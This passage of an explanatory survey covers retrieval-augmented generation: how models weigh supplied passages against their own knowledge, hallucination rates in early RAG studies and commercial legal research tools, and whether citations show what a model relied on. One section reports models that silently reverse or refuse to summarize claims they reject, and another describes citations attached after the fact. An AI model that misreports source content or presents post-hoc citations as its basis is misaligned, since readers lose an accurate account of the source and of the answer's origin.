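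To fix this, they added passages with swapped names to the training data and treated the swapped name as the correct answer. The ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on new questions with unseen answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%. A model trained this way follows the passage more closely, even when the passage is wrong.

### Which side wins in current models

When a passage conflicts with a current model's own knowledge, the model usually follows the passage unless something else in the prompt discourages this. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with one false sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The film's director was Gus Trikonis.) In a second test, the model first answered without the false sentence, then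 received it as a new source that disagreed. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the prompt included a warning that the document might contain errors and an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false sentence.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
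| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

A further version of the test suggests that ignorance isn't the main reason the models accept the false name. A model that doesn't know the director has no reason to reject a false one, and GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly on its own, and the others answered fewer. But this version reminded each model of its earlier answer before showing the false sentence. On the questions each had originally answered correctly, GPT-5.5 still switched to the false name 98.2% of the time, Claude 93.2%, and Llama 56.6%.

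Once the model has committed itself, familiarity with the subject does help it resist. In the second test, Claude gave in on 95.3% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 71.7% of those with the most. How often editors had changed the subject's Wikidata entry made no difference. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), which looks at facts that change over time or are in dispute, found that changeability predicted resistance better than popularity did. Both results may be right, since the director of a finished film doesn't change. If that paper's finding holds up, it's awkward for RAG, because people need fresh documents most for changeable facts.

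Jeripity Venkata attributes the contrast with 2021 to the quality of the text, because the other details in a passage with one swapped name still fit the old answer, while those in a fluent statement written for the purpose do not. That's plausible, but the 2026 experiment didn't vary the quality of the text. The models are also very different. Longpre and colleagues tested networks trained for one task, while the 2026 experiment tested assistants trained to work with whatever the user supplies.

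The instruction made the largest difference in the table, but it's less dependable than the last column suggests. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) collected facts on which a model consistently gave the same answer, then showed it full passages that agreed or disagreed with that answer. When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer 89.2% of the time beside an agreeing passage, 71.8% beside an implausible contradicting passage, and only 33.7% beside a plausible one. For example, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos to the planet's gravity, and an implausible one to a dance party. GPT-5.2 may have done so much worse here than GPT-5.5 did with single sentences because the passages were longer and realistic, and because it wasn't warned about errors.

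The opposite instruction doesn't fully work either. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to answer only from the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible contradicting passages than with agreeing ones. An operator who writes "use only the documents below" therefore can't count on the model to ignore what it learned in training.

Telling a model to check a passage can backfire. *FutureBench* (2026) examines prompts that tell a model to check the passage but also to treat it as the primary source. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini was given a false passage and answered correctly under an ordinary prompt, but gave the false name from the passage when told to verify it. Telling the model to treat the passage as the primary source increased the use of false passages even without the request to check.

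Small models have less knowledge of their own to draw on when a passage is wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three of them, from the Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with misleading passages. Of their 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name and only 4.3% gave the correct answer from memory. Most of the rest were wrong in some other way, so a misleading passage can lead to a wrong answer even when the model doesn't repeat the planted name.

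Larger models aren't reliably better at resisting false context, either. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with worked examples of false scientific and historical rules instead of retrieved passages. The text hinted that each rule was someone's private theory or an unsupported revision. Among answers that followed either the true rule or the false one, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the true rule 55.08% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.56%. Among Qwen3 models that had no later assistant training, the rate fell slightly, from 27.58% for the smallest to 24.12% for the largest. The larger models were, if anything, slightly easier to mislead, whereas in 2021 larger models relied more on what they had memorized.

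On some subjects, however, current models reject what they read and don't always report it faithfully. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarize 940 pairs of documents, identical except that one contained a claim the model agrees with and the other a claim it rejects. The subjects included health misinformation, social bias and mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which accepted nearly every false film director, accurately reported only 66.7% of the claims it rejects, compared with 99% of those it agrees with. On the sensitive subjects it often refused to summarize, which a user would notice. A 70-billion-parameter version of the open model Tulu 3 instead reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of those documents. Summarizing isn't question answering, but a RAG system that searches medical or political documents gives its generator much the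 same task.

Zahraei and colleagues traced much of this behavior to the stage of training that teaches a model to prefer some responses over others. They found little of it where the model had no firm belief, such as on open political questions, as long as the prompt asked for a direct summary. So the behavior depends on the subject of the question as well as on how well the model knows the answer.

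A developer could impose a fixed rule that the model always follows the passage, or always follows its weights, when the two conflict. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) compares methods of both kinds on questions where only the supplied context changes, and finds that each method does well with correct contexts or with wrong ones, but not with both. It proposes letting the user set in advance how far to trust the context, and combining that setting with evidence about how well the model knows each fact.

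Some models already seem to choose between the passage's answer and their own better than a fixed rule would. In *ClashEval* (2024), when the passage was right and the model's own answer was wrong, Claude Opus and GPT-4o gave the passage's answer equally often, about 90% of the time. But when the passage was wrong and the model's own answer was right, Claude Opus gave the passage's answer 31.3% of the time, compared with 60.8% for GPT-4o.

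It is less clear how often such conflicts occur in practice, because most of these experiments create them artificially. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) examined claims with real retrieved evidence and found fewer conflicts than in artificial test sets, but the verdicts models gave without evidence still disagreed with 58.09% of the evidence that supported a claim. The real evidence was also longer, less direct and more hedged than the artificial kind, so it may influence the models' answers less.

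## Does retrieval reduce hallucination, and by how much?

Language models usually follow the passages they receive, so retrieval should reduce false statements when it supplies true and relevant text. It greatly reduced them in both of the studies that first measured the effect, but the models were small and their tasks largely left open which facts to state. In legal research, the question determines which facts matter. When researchers tested commercial legal research tools in 2024, between a sixth and a third of the answers still contained a hallucination.

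### Quiz clues in 2020

Lewis and colleagues' main evidence came from generating clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, in which contestants hear a fact and name the thing it describes. The model received the answer and had to write the clue. Given "Washington", BART without retrieval wrote that the state has the largest number of counties in the US, which is false. RAG-Token wrote that it is the only state named after a president. For *The Divine Comedy*, BART listed the three parts as the Inferno, the Purgatorio and the Purgatorio, repeating the second part and omitting the Paradiso.

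Judges compared 452 pairs of clues, one from each model, and decided which was more factual. A clue counted as factual if trusted outside sources could confirm it, and Lewis and colleagues encouraged the judges to look things up online. They also randomized the order of the clues, mixed in test items with known answers, and discarded the ratings of two judges who did badly on those items.

| Verdict on factuality | Share of pairs |
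|---|---|
| RAG's clue better | 42.7% |
| BART's clue better | 7.1% |
| Both good | 11.7% |
| Both poor | 17.7% |
| No majority among the judges | 20.8% |

The share of pairs in which both clues were factual is 11.7% in the paper's table but 17% in its running text. The table's rows add up to 100%, so the 17% probably comes from the row for two poor clues.

Judges preferred RAG's clue six times as often as BART's, but this doesn't measure how often either model hallucinated, because a judge could prefer one of two flawed clues. If judges called a clue "better" only when it was factual and the other wasn't, then roughly 76% of BART's clues and 31% of RAG's were unfactual among the pairs with a majority verdict. Retrieval would then have reduced the share of unfactual clues by more than half.

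The reduction looks much smaller on Natural Questions, where the model can't choose which fact to state. Lewis and colleagues compare RAG with T5-large, a model of similar size that answers from its weights. T5-large got 28.9% of the questions right and RAG-Sequence got 44.5%, so the share of wrong answers fell from 71.1% to 55.5%, or by about a fifth. These scores use exact match, which marks some correct answers as wrong, and the two systems use different language models, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the effect of retrieval. Still, a clue writer who finds a passage about Washington's name can use that fact, but the same passage doesn't help someone who has to answer a question about counties.

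### Conversation in 2021

*Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021), the study most often cited for the claim, came from the same Facebook laboratory. It used Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of written conversations between two people, one of whom could look up sentences from Wikipedia while chatting. The models had to write that person's next reply, with or without passages from all of Wikipedia.

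For the main test, researchers from the laboratory judged 100 replies from each model, on topics absent from the training conversations. They saw the conversation, the human's reply, the Wikipedia text it was based on, and the retrieved passage that shared the most words with the model's reply. Among other things, they decided whether the model's reply contained some correct knowledge and whether any of it was factually wrong or mixed up ideas, and both could be true of the same reply.

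| Model | Passages | Some correct knowledge | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 0 | 34.1% | 68.2% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 94.9% | 9.6% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 93.2% | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 88.7% | 21.5% |
| RAG-Token with re-ranker | 5 | 97.7% | 20.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 96.1% | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 81.4% | 19.8% |

FiD-RAG is Fusion-in-Decoder with a retriever that was first trained as part of a RAG model. Two other variants, which processed each conversation turn separately, hallucinated in 15.6% and 21.0% of replies.

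In a conversation about the French footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that he was born in 1931 and had played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token gave his correct birth year, 1977, and called him a French coach and former player.

The paper's introduction gives the reduction as "over 60%". That figure matches the drop in percentage points from BART (68.2%) to the best model (7.9%). In relative terms, the best model hallucinated 88% less often than BART, and the worst retrieval model 68% less often. The usual summary of the paper therefore understates the relative reduction, at least for these models.

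The judges could probably tell which replies came from the model without retrieval, because those replies had no retrieved passage to show. They also worked in the laboratory that developed the method. Neither fact is likely to explain a gap of 47 to 60 points, but both are reasons not to read much into its exact size.

### More passages and better ranking

The rest of the table gets much less attention. With 25 passages instead of 5, the share of replies containing hallucinations rose from 7.9% to 19.8% for FiD-RAG and from 17.0% to 21.5% for RAG-Token. With 100 replies per model, the standard error of such differences is around five points, so chance could easily explain RAG-Token's increase but probably not FiD-RAG's.

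A re-ranker is a second model that compares the question with each fetched passage more closely and reorders the list. When Shuster and colleagues added one to RAG-Token, the share of replies with some correct knowledge rose from 93.2% to 97.7%, and hallucination rose from 17.0% to 20.9%. The increase in hallucination is also within the range of chance, but the result gives no evidence that better ranking reduces hallucination. The two percentages for the re-ranked model add up to 118.6%, so in at least 18.6% of ratings, the rater marked the same reply as containing both correct knowledge and hallucination.

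Human judgments are expensive, so Shuster and colleagues also introduced an automatic measure, Knowledge F1. It compares the words of the model's reply with the Wikipedia sentence that the human had used at that point in the conversation. If $P$ is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the sentence, and $R$ is the share of the sentence's words that also occur in the reply, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

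If the sentence has ten words, the reply has eight, and they share four, then $P$ is 0.5, $R$ is 0.4 and the score is about 0.44, or 44 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. Ordinary F1 compares the model's reply with the human's reply instead, so phrases like "I love him too" can raise the score even though they contain no information.

On topics that the training data covered, BART scored 17.7 for Knowledge F1 without retrieval and 26.0 as part of RAG-Token. When BART received the exact sentence the human had used, it scored 61.2. The human replies scored only 35.9, because people paraphrase and leave things out. A model that copied the sentence word for word would score 100, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better reply.

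Across the nine models that the judges rated, Knowledge F1 had a correlation of −0.95 with hallucination, compared with −0.55 for ordinary F1. That's impressive, but nine models is a small sample, and BART without retrieval is so far from the other eight that it could account for much of the correlation. Knowledge F1 also doesn't measure whether a response is true. Changing Henry's birth year from 1977 to 1931 alters one word and barely changes the score. With the re-ranker, Knowledge F1 on new topics rose from 22.7 to 24.4 even though the judges found more hallucination.

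Because the measure takes little effort to compute, the researchers could test many more settings with it. On familiar topics, FiD-RAG scored 27.7 with 5 passages, 21.2 with 25 and 15.9 with 100, which is below the 17.7 that BART scored without any passages. RAG-Sequence stayed between 27.4 and 27.9 however many passages it received. It evaluates a possible reply using one passage at a time, so it has less opportunity to blend facts from different passages. But blending can't be the whole explanation, since FiD-RAG uses its passages together and still had the lowest hallucination rate of all with five.

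This seems to contradict Izacard and Grave, who got better answers from Fusion-in-Decoder when they increased the number of passages from 10 to 100. The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Each extra passage is another chance to find the one fact a short answer needs. But a conversational reply can include several facts, so extra passages also give the model more to mix up.

When RAG-Token went from 5 passages to 25, its ordinary F1 stayed the same or improved slightly, and it became better at predicting the words of the human replies. A developer who tuned the system on those measures would have chosen 25 passages, even though the judges found the replies less truthful at that setting.

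The way a model picks its words matters too. Beam search keeps several likely continuations and returns the one with the highest overall probability, while sampling picks words partly at random to make the text more varied. With beam search, retrieval raised Knowledge F1 from 17.6 to 27.8 in FiD-RAG with a re-ranker. The same system scored 20.2 with a fairly free form of sampling, which erased about three quarters of that gain.

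### Why these rates don't transfer to question answering

A chatbot can have a low hallucination rate even if its retriever often misses the specific fact a human would use. On new topics, the top five passages from a retriever trained within RAG contained the sentence the human used only 33.7% of the time, yet RAG-Token with five passages gave some correct knowledge in 93.2% of its replies. This is possible because a chat about Thierry Henry, for example, can use almost any true fact about him, whereas answering a question about which clubs he managed requires the passage about those clubs.

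The models were also tiny by current standards, and without retrieval most of BART's replies contained something false, so retrieval had many errors to correct. Larger models did not make better use of the passages in this study. With the same retriever, the dialogue model BlenderBot scored 21.3 for Knowledge F1 on new topics at 90 million parameters and 18.7 at 3 billion. Shuster and colleagues suggest that the larger model relied more on its conversational fluency and less on the retrieved text.

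Retrieval helped more on new topics than on those familiar from training. The largest highlighted gain in Knowledge F1 was 85% on new topics and 70% on familiar ones, as expected if retrieved passages mainly supply facts missing from the model's weights.

A reply can also agree with its source and still be false. In another reply about Henry, FiD-RAG called him the current manager of the French club Monaco. He had held that job when the researchers' copy of Wikipedia was made, but he no longer did. Such an error may not matter to anyone in a chat, but in law an outdated source can reverse the answer.

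### "Hallucination-free" legal research

In a widely reported case, a New York court sanctioned a lawyer who had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Companies that sell legal databases offered RAG as the solution to such hallucinations. LexisNexis advertised linked legal citations that were "100% hallucination-free". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, wrote that its assistant does not make up facts. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations in the company's Westlaw research tool "to nearly zero".

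None of the companies had published evidence for this claim, according to *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic test of AI legal research tools. The team, mostly from Stanford, tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles about legal practice by the company's own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without a search tool.

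Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test AI-Assisted Research and granted access only after Magesh and colleagues had released their first results. They tested the other systems between March 22 and April 22, 2024, and AI-Assisted Research in the last full week of May.

They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the products failed. The questions fall into four groups:

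- 80 were general research questions, including some from practice materials for the bar exam.
- 70 depended on the place or the date, such as whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote the opinion in a given case.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.

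The researchers graded each answer by hand in two steps. They first marked it correct if it was factually right and relevant, or incorrect if it contained any false information. They then checked the sources of the correct answers. For example, an answer saying that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established this, misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, and ungrounded if it cites nothing.

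Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They call refusals and ungrounded answers incomplete, and they count an answer as accurate only if it is correct and grounded.

This definition covers more than false statements. An answer that is right about same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda* counts as a hallucination, though the judges in the conversation study, who looked for factual errors, would have had no reason to object to it. RAG research commonly requires only that the retrieved text support the answer, but Magesh and colleagues also require the source to be good law in the right jurisdiction.

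| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

A fourth person regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them, so some individual grades are open to dispute. With 202 questions, the sampling error is about five points either way for a rate of 17% and between six and seven points for 33%. The grading disagreements and sampling error are far too small to support a claim of zero hallucinations.

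All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary by the research institute behind the study, calls this a substantial improvement. But a product can lower its rate by declining to answer, as Ask Practical Law AI often did. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers contained hallucinations, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and 46% of Ask Practical Law AI's. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

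The comparison with GPT-4 is also less controlled than the ones in the Facebook studies, which used the same generator with and without passages. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but its instructions and any further processing are secret. The researchers told GPT-4 to cite cases and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. This made its answers easier to compare with the products', but it may have led GPT-4 to guess when it would otherwise have expressed doubt. Some of the difference could therefore come from these instructions.

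Answer length explains part of the gap between Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of 17% and Westlaw's 33%. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement makes the whole answer count as a hallucination. If errors were independent and Westlaw made them at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26% of its answers would be hallucinations. By this rough calculation, length accounts for about half of the gap.

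### Where the legal answers went wrong

The products list the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and suggest causes for the hallucinations. The table gives the share of each product's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. A hallucination can have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
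|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to find the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Used a source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was failing to retrieve the right text, while Westlaw's was misinterpreting the text it retrieved. The label "hallucination" therefore covers faults in different parts of the system, and a better retriever would have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw. These explanations are likely but not certain, because the researchers couldn't see exactly which pieces of text the language model received.

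In one search failure, a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who doesn't exist, and it described *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge decided. Magesh and colleagues think the order's embedding was similar to the question's because the order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and the plaintiff's name is William Luther. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about moral turpitude, a similar-sounding but unrelated concept.

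In other cases, finding the right source required legal reasoning before the search. A bar exam question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The real issue was negligence, but a search that matches the wording of the question is unlikely to find material on that.

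Westlaw's reading errors are more surprising because the tool often had the correct text. The opinion in a case about the online game Second Life reports that the company behind the game had announced it would recognize players' intellectual property. Westlaw's tool attributed that position to the court. In several other answers, the tool stated the opposite of what the cited court had decided.

An answer can also agree with its passage and still be false. In a preliminary test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws and linked to a real case that no court had overturned. That case described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, so the answer was wrong about current law. It could still count as faithful if faithfulness requires only that the retrieved text support the answer.

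Westlaw's database flags overruled cases, but in numerous answers its tool still stated a rule from an overruled case, without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software writes the statement first, then adds citations and leaves out any case with a warning flag. If so, the flags made some errors harder to notice, because the missing citation was the reader's best clue that the statement was out of date.

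The products handled some difficult questions well. One question contained the false premise that a six-year time limit applied to certain lawsuits by employees who report fraud against the government. Lexis+ AI corrected the mistake and cited the section that Congress had since amended. Overall, accuracy was highest on questions with false premises. Hallucination was common on general questions and slightly more common on those that depended on place or time.

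### The vendors' replies and the age of the test

LexisNexis responded by advertising the result in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which emphasizes that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. That is true, but the two products had almost the same hallucination rate. The difference in accuracy came from the many questions that Ask Practical Law AI left unanswered or answered without sources.

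The company also clarified that no generative AI tool can be 100% accurate, and that it promises only that all *linked* citations are free of hallucinations. A citation is hallucination-free in this sense if its link leads to a real document. Magesh and colleagues object that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. They also cite a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases from 2025. If those citations had links, they would break even this narrow promise.

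Before the test, Thomson Reuters had used "hallucination" in more than one way. One executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another defined hallucinations as responses that sound plausible but are completely false. Under either definition, an answer that misstates one point of a real case might not count. Because definitions differed, buyers could not directly compare the companies' claims.

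LexisNexis had a stronger objection about the age of the results. It had just released a second version of Lexis+ AI, with a changed retrieval system that it said addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing the product in April 2024, and they agree that their results don't cover the new version. They had also noticed answers changing during the test. The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025, but its tests still dated from spring 2024. For this reason, *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on the legal research site LLRX, advises lawyers to read the study with caution.

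The questions were also hard on purpose. Magesh and colleagues wanted to find out whether RAG had solved the problem of hallucination, as the vendors claimed, and the test was more than adequate for that. They say they weren't trying to estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in daily use, which would require the vendors' records of real questions. The results also don't show how far a lawyer in late 2026 should trust the current version of either product.

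### What determines the size of the effect now

Generators have improved greatly since these tests, which changes results both with and without retrieval. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on its own, so retrieval has less to correct on well-known subjects. It should still help a lot with obscure facts, private documents and events after the model's training.

A stronger model should also make fewer errors in reading passages, which were Westlaw's main problem in 2024. But reading a passage correctly doesn't help if it is wrong, outdated or about something else. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 adopted a single false sentence about a film or book more than 98% of the time. Such a model could repeat an overruled precedent just as readily. As generators improve, a growing share of the remaining errors probably comes from the corpus and the retriever, including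 cases where the search returns too little of the information needed to answer the question.

How much retrieval reduces errors depends on how often the model errs without it, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose the retriever finds a good passage for 90% of questions, and the model then errs 1% of the time. For the other 10% it finds a misleading passage, and the model errs half the time. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. If the model would get 40% of the questions wrong without retrieval, retrieval reduces errors by 85%. If it would get 10% wrong, the reduction is 41%. If it would get only 5% wrong, retrieval slightly increases the error rate.

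## Does a citation show where an answer came from?

Retrieval doesn't prevent every wrong answer, and the usual remedy is to cite a source after each statement so that readers can catch the mistakes. A footnote in a scholarly book normally means that the author read the source, took the point from it and judged that it supports the sentence. A citation from a RAG system can mean all of this or much less.

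### Four meanings of one link

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" Nearly every language model can answer "Berlin" from its weights. Suppose a model does so, although the retriever has also fetched two passages. One states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the other praises Berlin's nightlife. The model then attaches the passage about the capital because it agrees with the answer. A reader could take the link to mean any of four things:

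1. The retriever fetched the passage. That's true, but it fetched the nightlife passage too. A list of everything fetched may not contain the answer at all, even when the model gets it right, as sometimes happened with Lewis and colleagues' model.

2. The passage is on the topic. This is also true of both passages, at least if the topic is Berlin.

3. The passage supports the statement. This is true only of the passage about the capital, and a reader can confirm it by opening the link.

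4. The model relied on the passage. In this example it didn't, but the reader has no way to tell. The answer and the link would look exactly the same if the model had taken "Berlin" from the passage.

A model can answer from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then find a passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If it matches only words, it may instead cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife, which doesn't support the answer. A model can also rely on a passage that doesn't support its statement, for example by guessing the capital from a text about where the German parliament meets. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and helped cause it.

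Some systems finish the answer first and then search for sources to attach, so their citations can't record what the model relied on. Others have the model write the citations together with the answer. These citations can reflect what the model relied on, but they aren't guaranteed to.

An operator who finds a wrong date in an answer needs to know whether the answer relied on a passage. Correcting the passage should correct the answer if the date came from there, but the error may remain if the date came from the model's weights.

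Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go further in *Cited but Unused*, arguing that a passage that agrees with a claim doesn't confirm it unless the claim came from that passage. That seems too strong. An encyclopedia entry on Berlin is equally good evidence that Berlin is Germany's capital however the model produced its answer. The greater danger is that a model that selects passages for agreement with its answer may skip a retrieved passage that contradicts it, and the reader sees only the passage it selected.

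### How researchers measure support

The common standard for support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary reader would agree that "According to this source, [statement]." In their example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 25, 1943) and the release date of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). The passage doesn't give his age, but a reader can work it out from the dates, so the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out is attributable to the passage.

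A chatbot would more likely write "He was 25 years old." Raters can't judge that sentence without the conversation around it, so they first have to expand it into a full statement with the name and the album. They may also need background knowledge. Another example gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement to check is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Besides adding the figures, raters have to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the theatrical versions.

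Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the source's truth and reliability from the standard and assign them to separate measures. A system can cite a planted or outdated document as readily as a sound one, so *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) scores the credibility of cited sources separately from how well they support the statements.

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) turned the standard into two scores that a program can compute. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. A citation counts as contributing if its sentence is fully supported and either its passage supports the sentence alone or the other cited passages can't support the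 sentence without it.

Here is a made-up answer about Berlin with four sentences and five citations:

| Sentence | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany. | A states this; B describes the nightlife | Yes | A |
| It became the capital of reunified Germany in 1990 and has about 3.7 million inhabitants. | C gives the date; D gives the population | Yes | C and D |
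| It is the largest city in the European Union. | E gives only Berlin's population | No | None |
| It lies on the river Spree. | None | No | None |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so citation recall is 50%. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 60%. Citations C and D both count, even though neither fully supports the sentence alone, because removing either would leave half the sentence unsupported. All four sentences are true, but that doesn't affect either score.

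Gao and colleagues used a language model with 11 billion weights to check whether passages support a sentence. Its judgments matched those of human raters 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. With five passages in the prompt, the 2023 version of ChatGPT reached 73.6% recall and 72.5% precision on ambiguous factual questions. Both fell to about 50% on requests for explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and to about 21% on questions that require a list as an answer.

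A system can raise these scores without giving better answers. If it returns the top passage and cites it, the scores are almost perfect, whether or not the passage answers the question. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the best automatic recall. On the answers that people also rated, this raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-rated recall by only 4.6. Apparently, this selection also favored answers that the judging model had mistakenly scored too high.

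One of their comparisons is close to the Berlin example. ChatGPT answered without any passages, and a search program then attached the best match to each sentence. On the ambiguous factual questions, these answers were nearly as correct as those written with passages (38.3% against 40.4%), but their citation recall was only 26.7%, compared with 73.6%. Many sentences were correct but not similar enough to any retrieved passage for the search to find their support. Answers from memory get poor support scores when a simple search adds the citations. If the model sees the passages while it writes, it can answer from memory and cite a passage that agrees, and you can't tell this from the support score.

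A later experiment shows that citations can score well for support without recording what the model relied on. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B wrote answers with citations that scored 61.4% for recall and 58.1% for precision on Gao and colleagues' benchmark. The researchers then removed the citations and had a model with 8 billion parameters add its own. Recall fell to 54.8% and precision rose to 65.9%, so the combined F1 score barely changed, from 59.7 to 59.8. The smaller model's citations scored as well overall as Llama's, although they can't be a record of what Llama relied on when it wrote the answers.

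### Testing whether the model used the passage

Wallat and colleagues propose two conditions for a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its statement or get the statement from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same.

They tested the second condition on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to give answers with sources. The model answered questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages supplied for each. The researchers then took short cited phrases, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", appended them to other documents, and asked the questions again. A bare phrase at the end of a document is not a factual claim, so adding one gave no good reason to cite that document for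 it.

| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for the phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

These rates cover only cases where the new answer repeated the original phrase, which happened 63–70% of the time. The abstract describes the result as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, but that figure comes from documents the researchers altered to attract a citation. The rate for ordinary citations could be much lower. The model may also have taken its answer from an intact passage and added the altered one as a second source. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Command R+ cites partly by matching words, but weaker evidence that its answers came from memory. Wallat and colleagues call for tests on more models.

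van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the same behavior inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, once with a sentence that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to open a citation bracket after its answer or to end the sentence.

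Much of the decision depended on whether the same name, here "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. An early layer of the network marked the repeated name, and later layers built on that mark. The values at the answer word, "Kampala", weren't among the most decisive, although one would expect them to be if the model cited the document because it took the answer from it. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components involved by 20%, they restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly changed the answers. This suggests that citing and answering run partly in parallel. But the main analysis used one small model and questions with a single sentence pattern, and the method identifies components without tracing how information passes between them.

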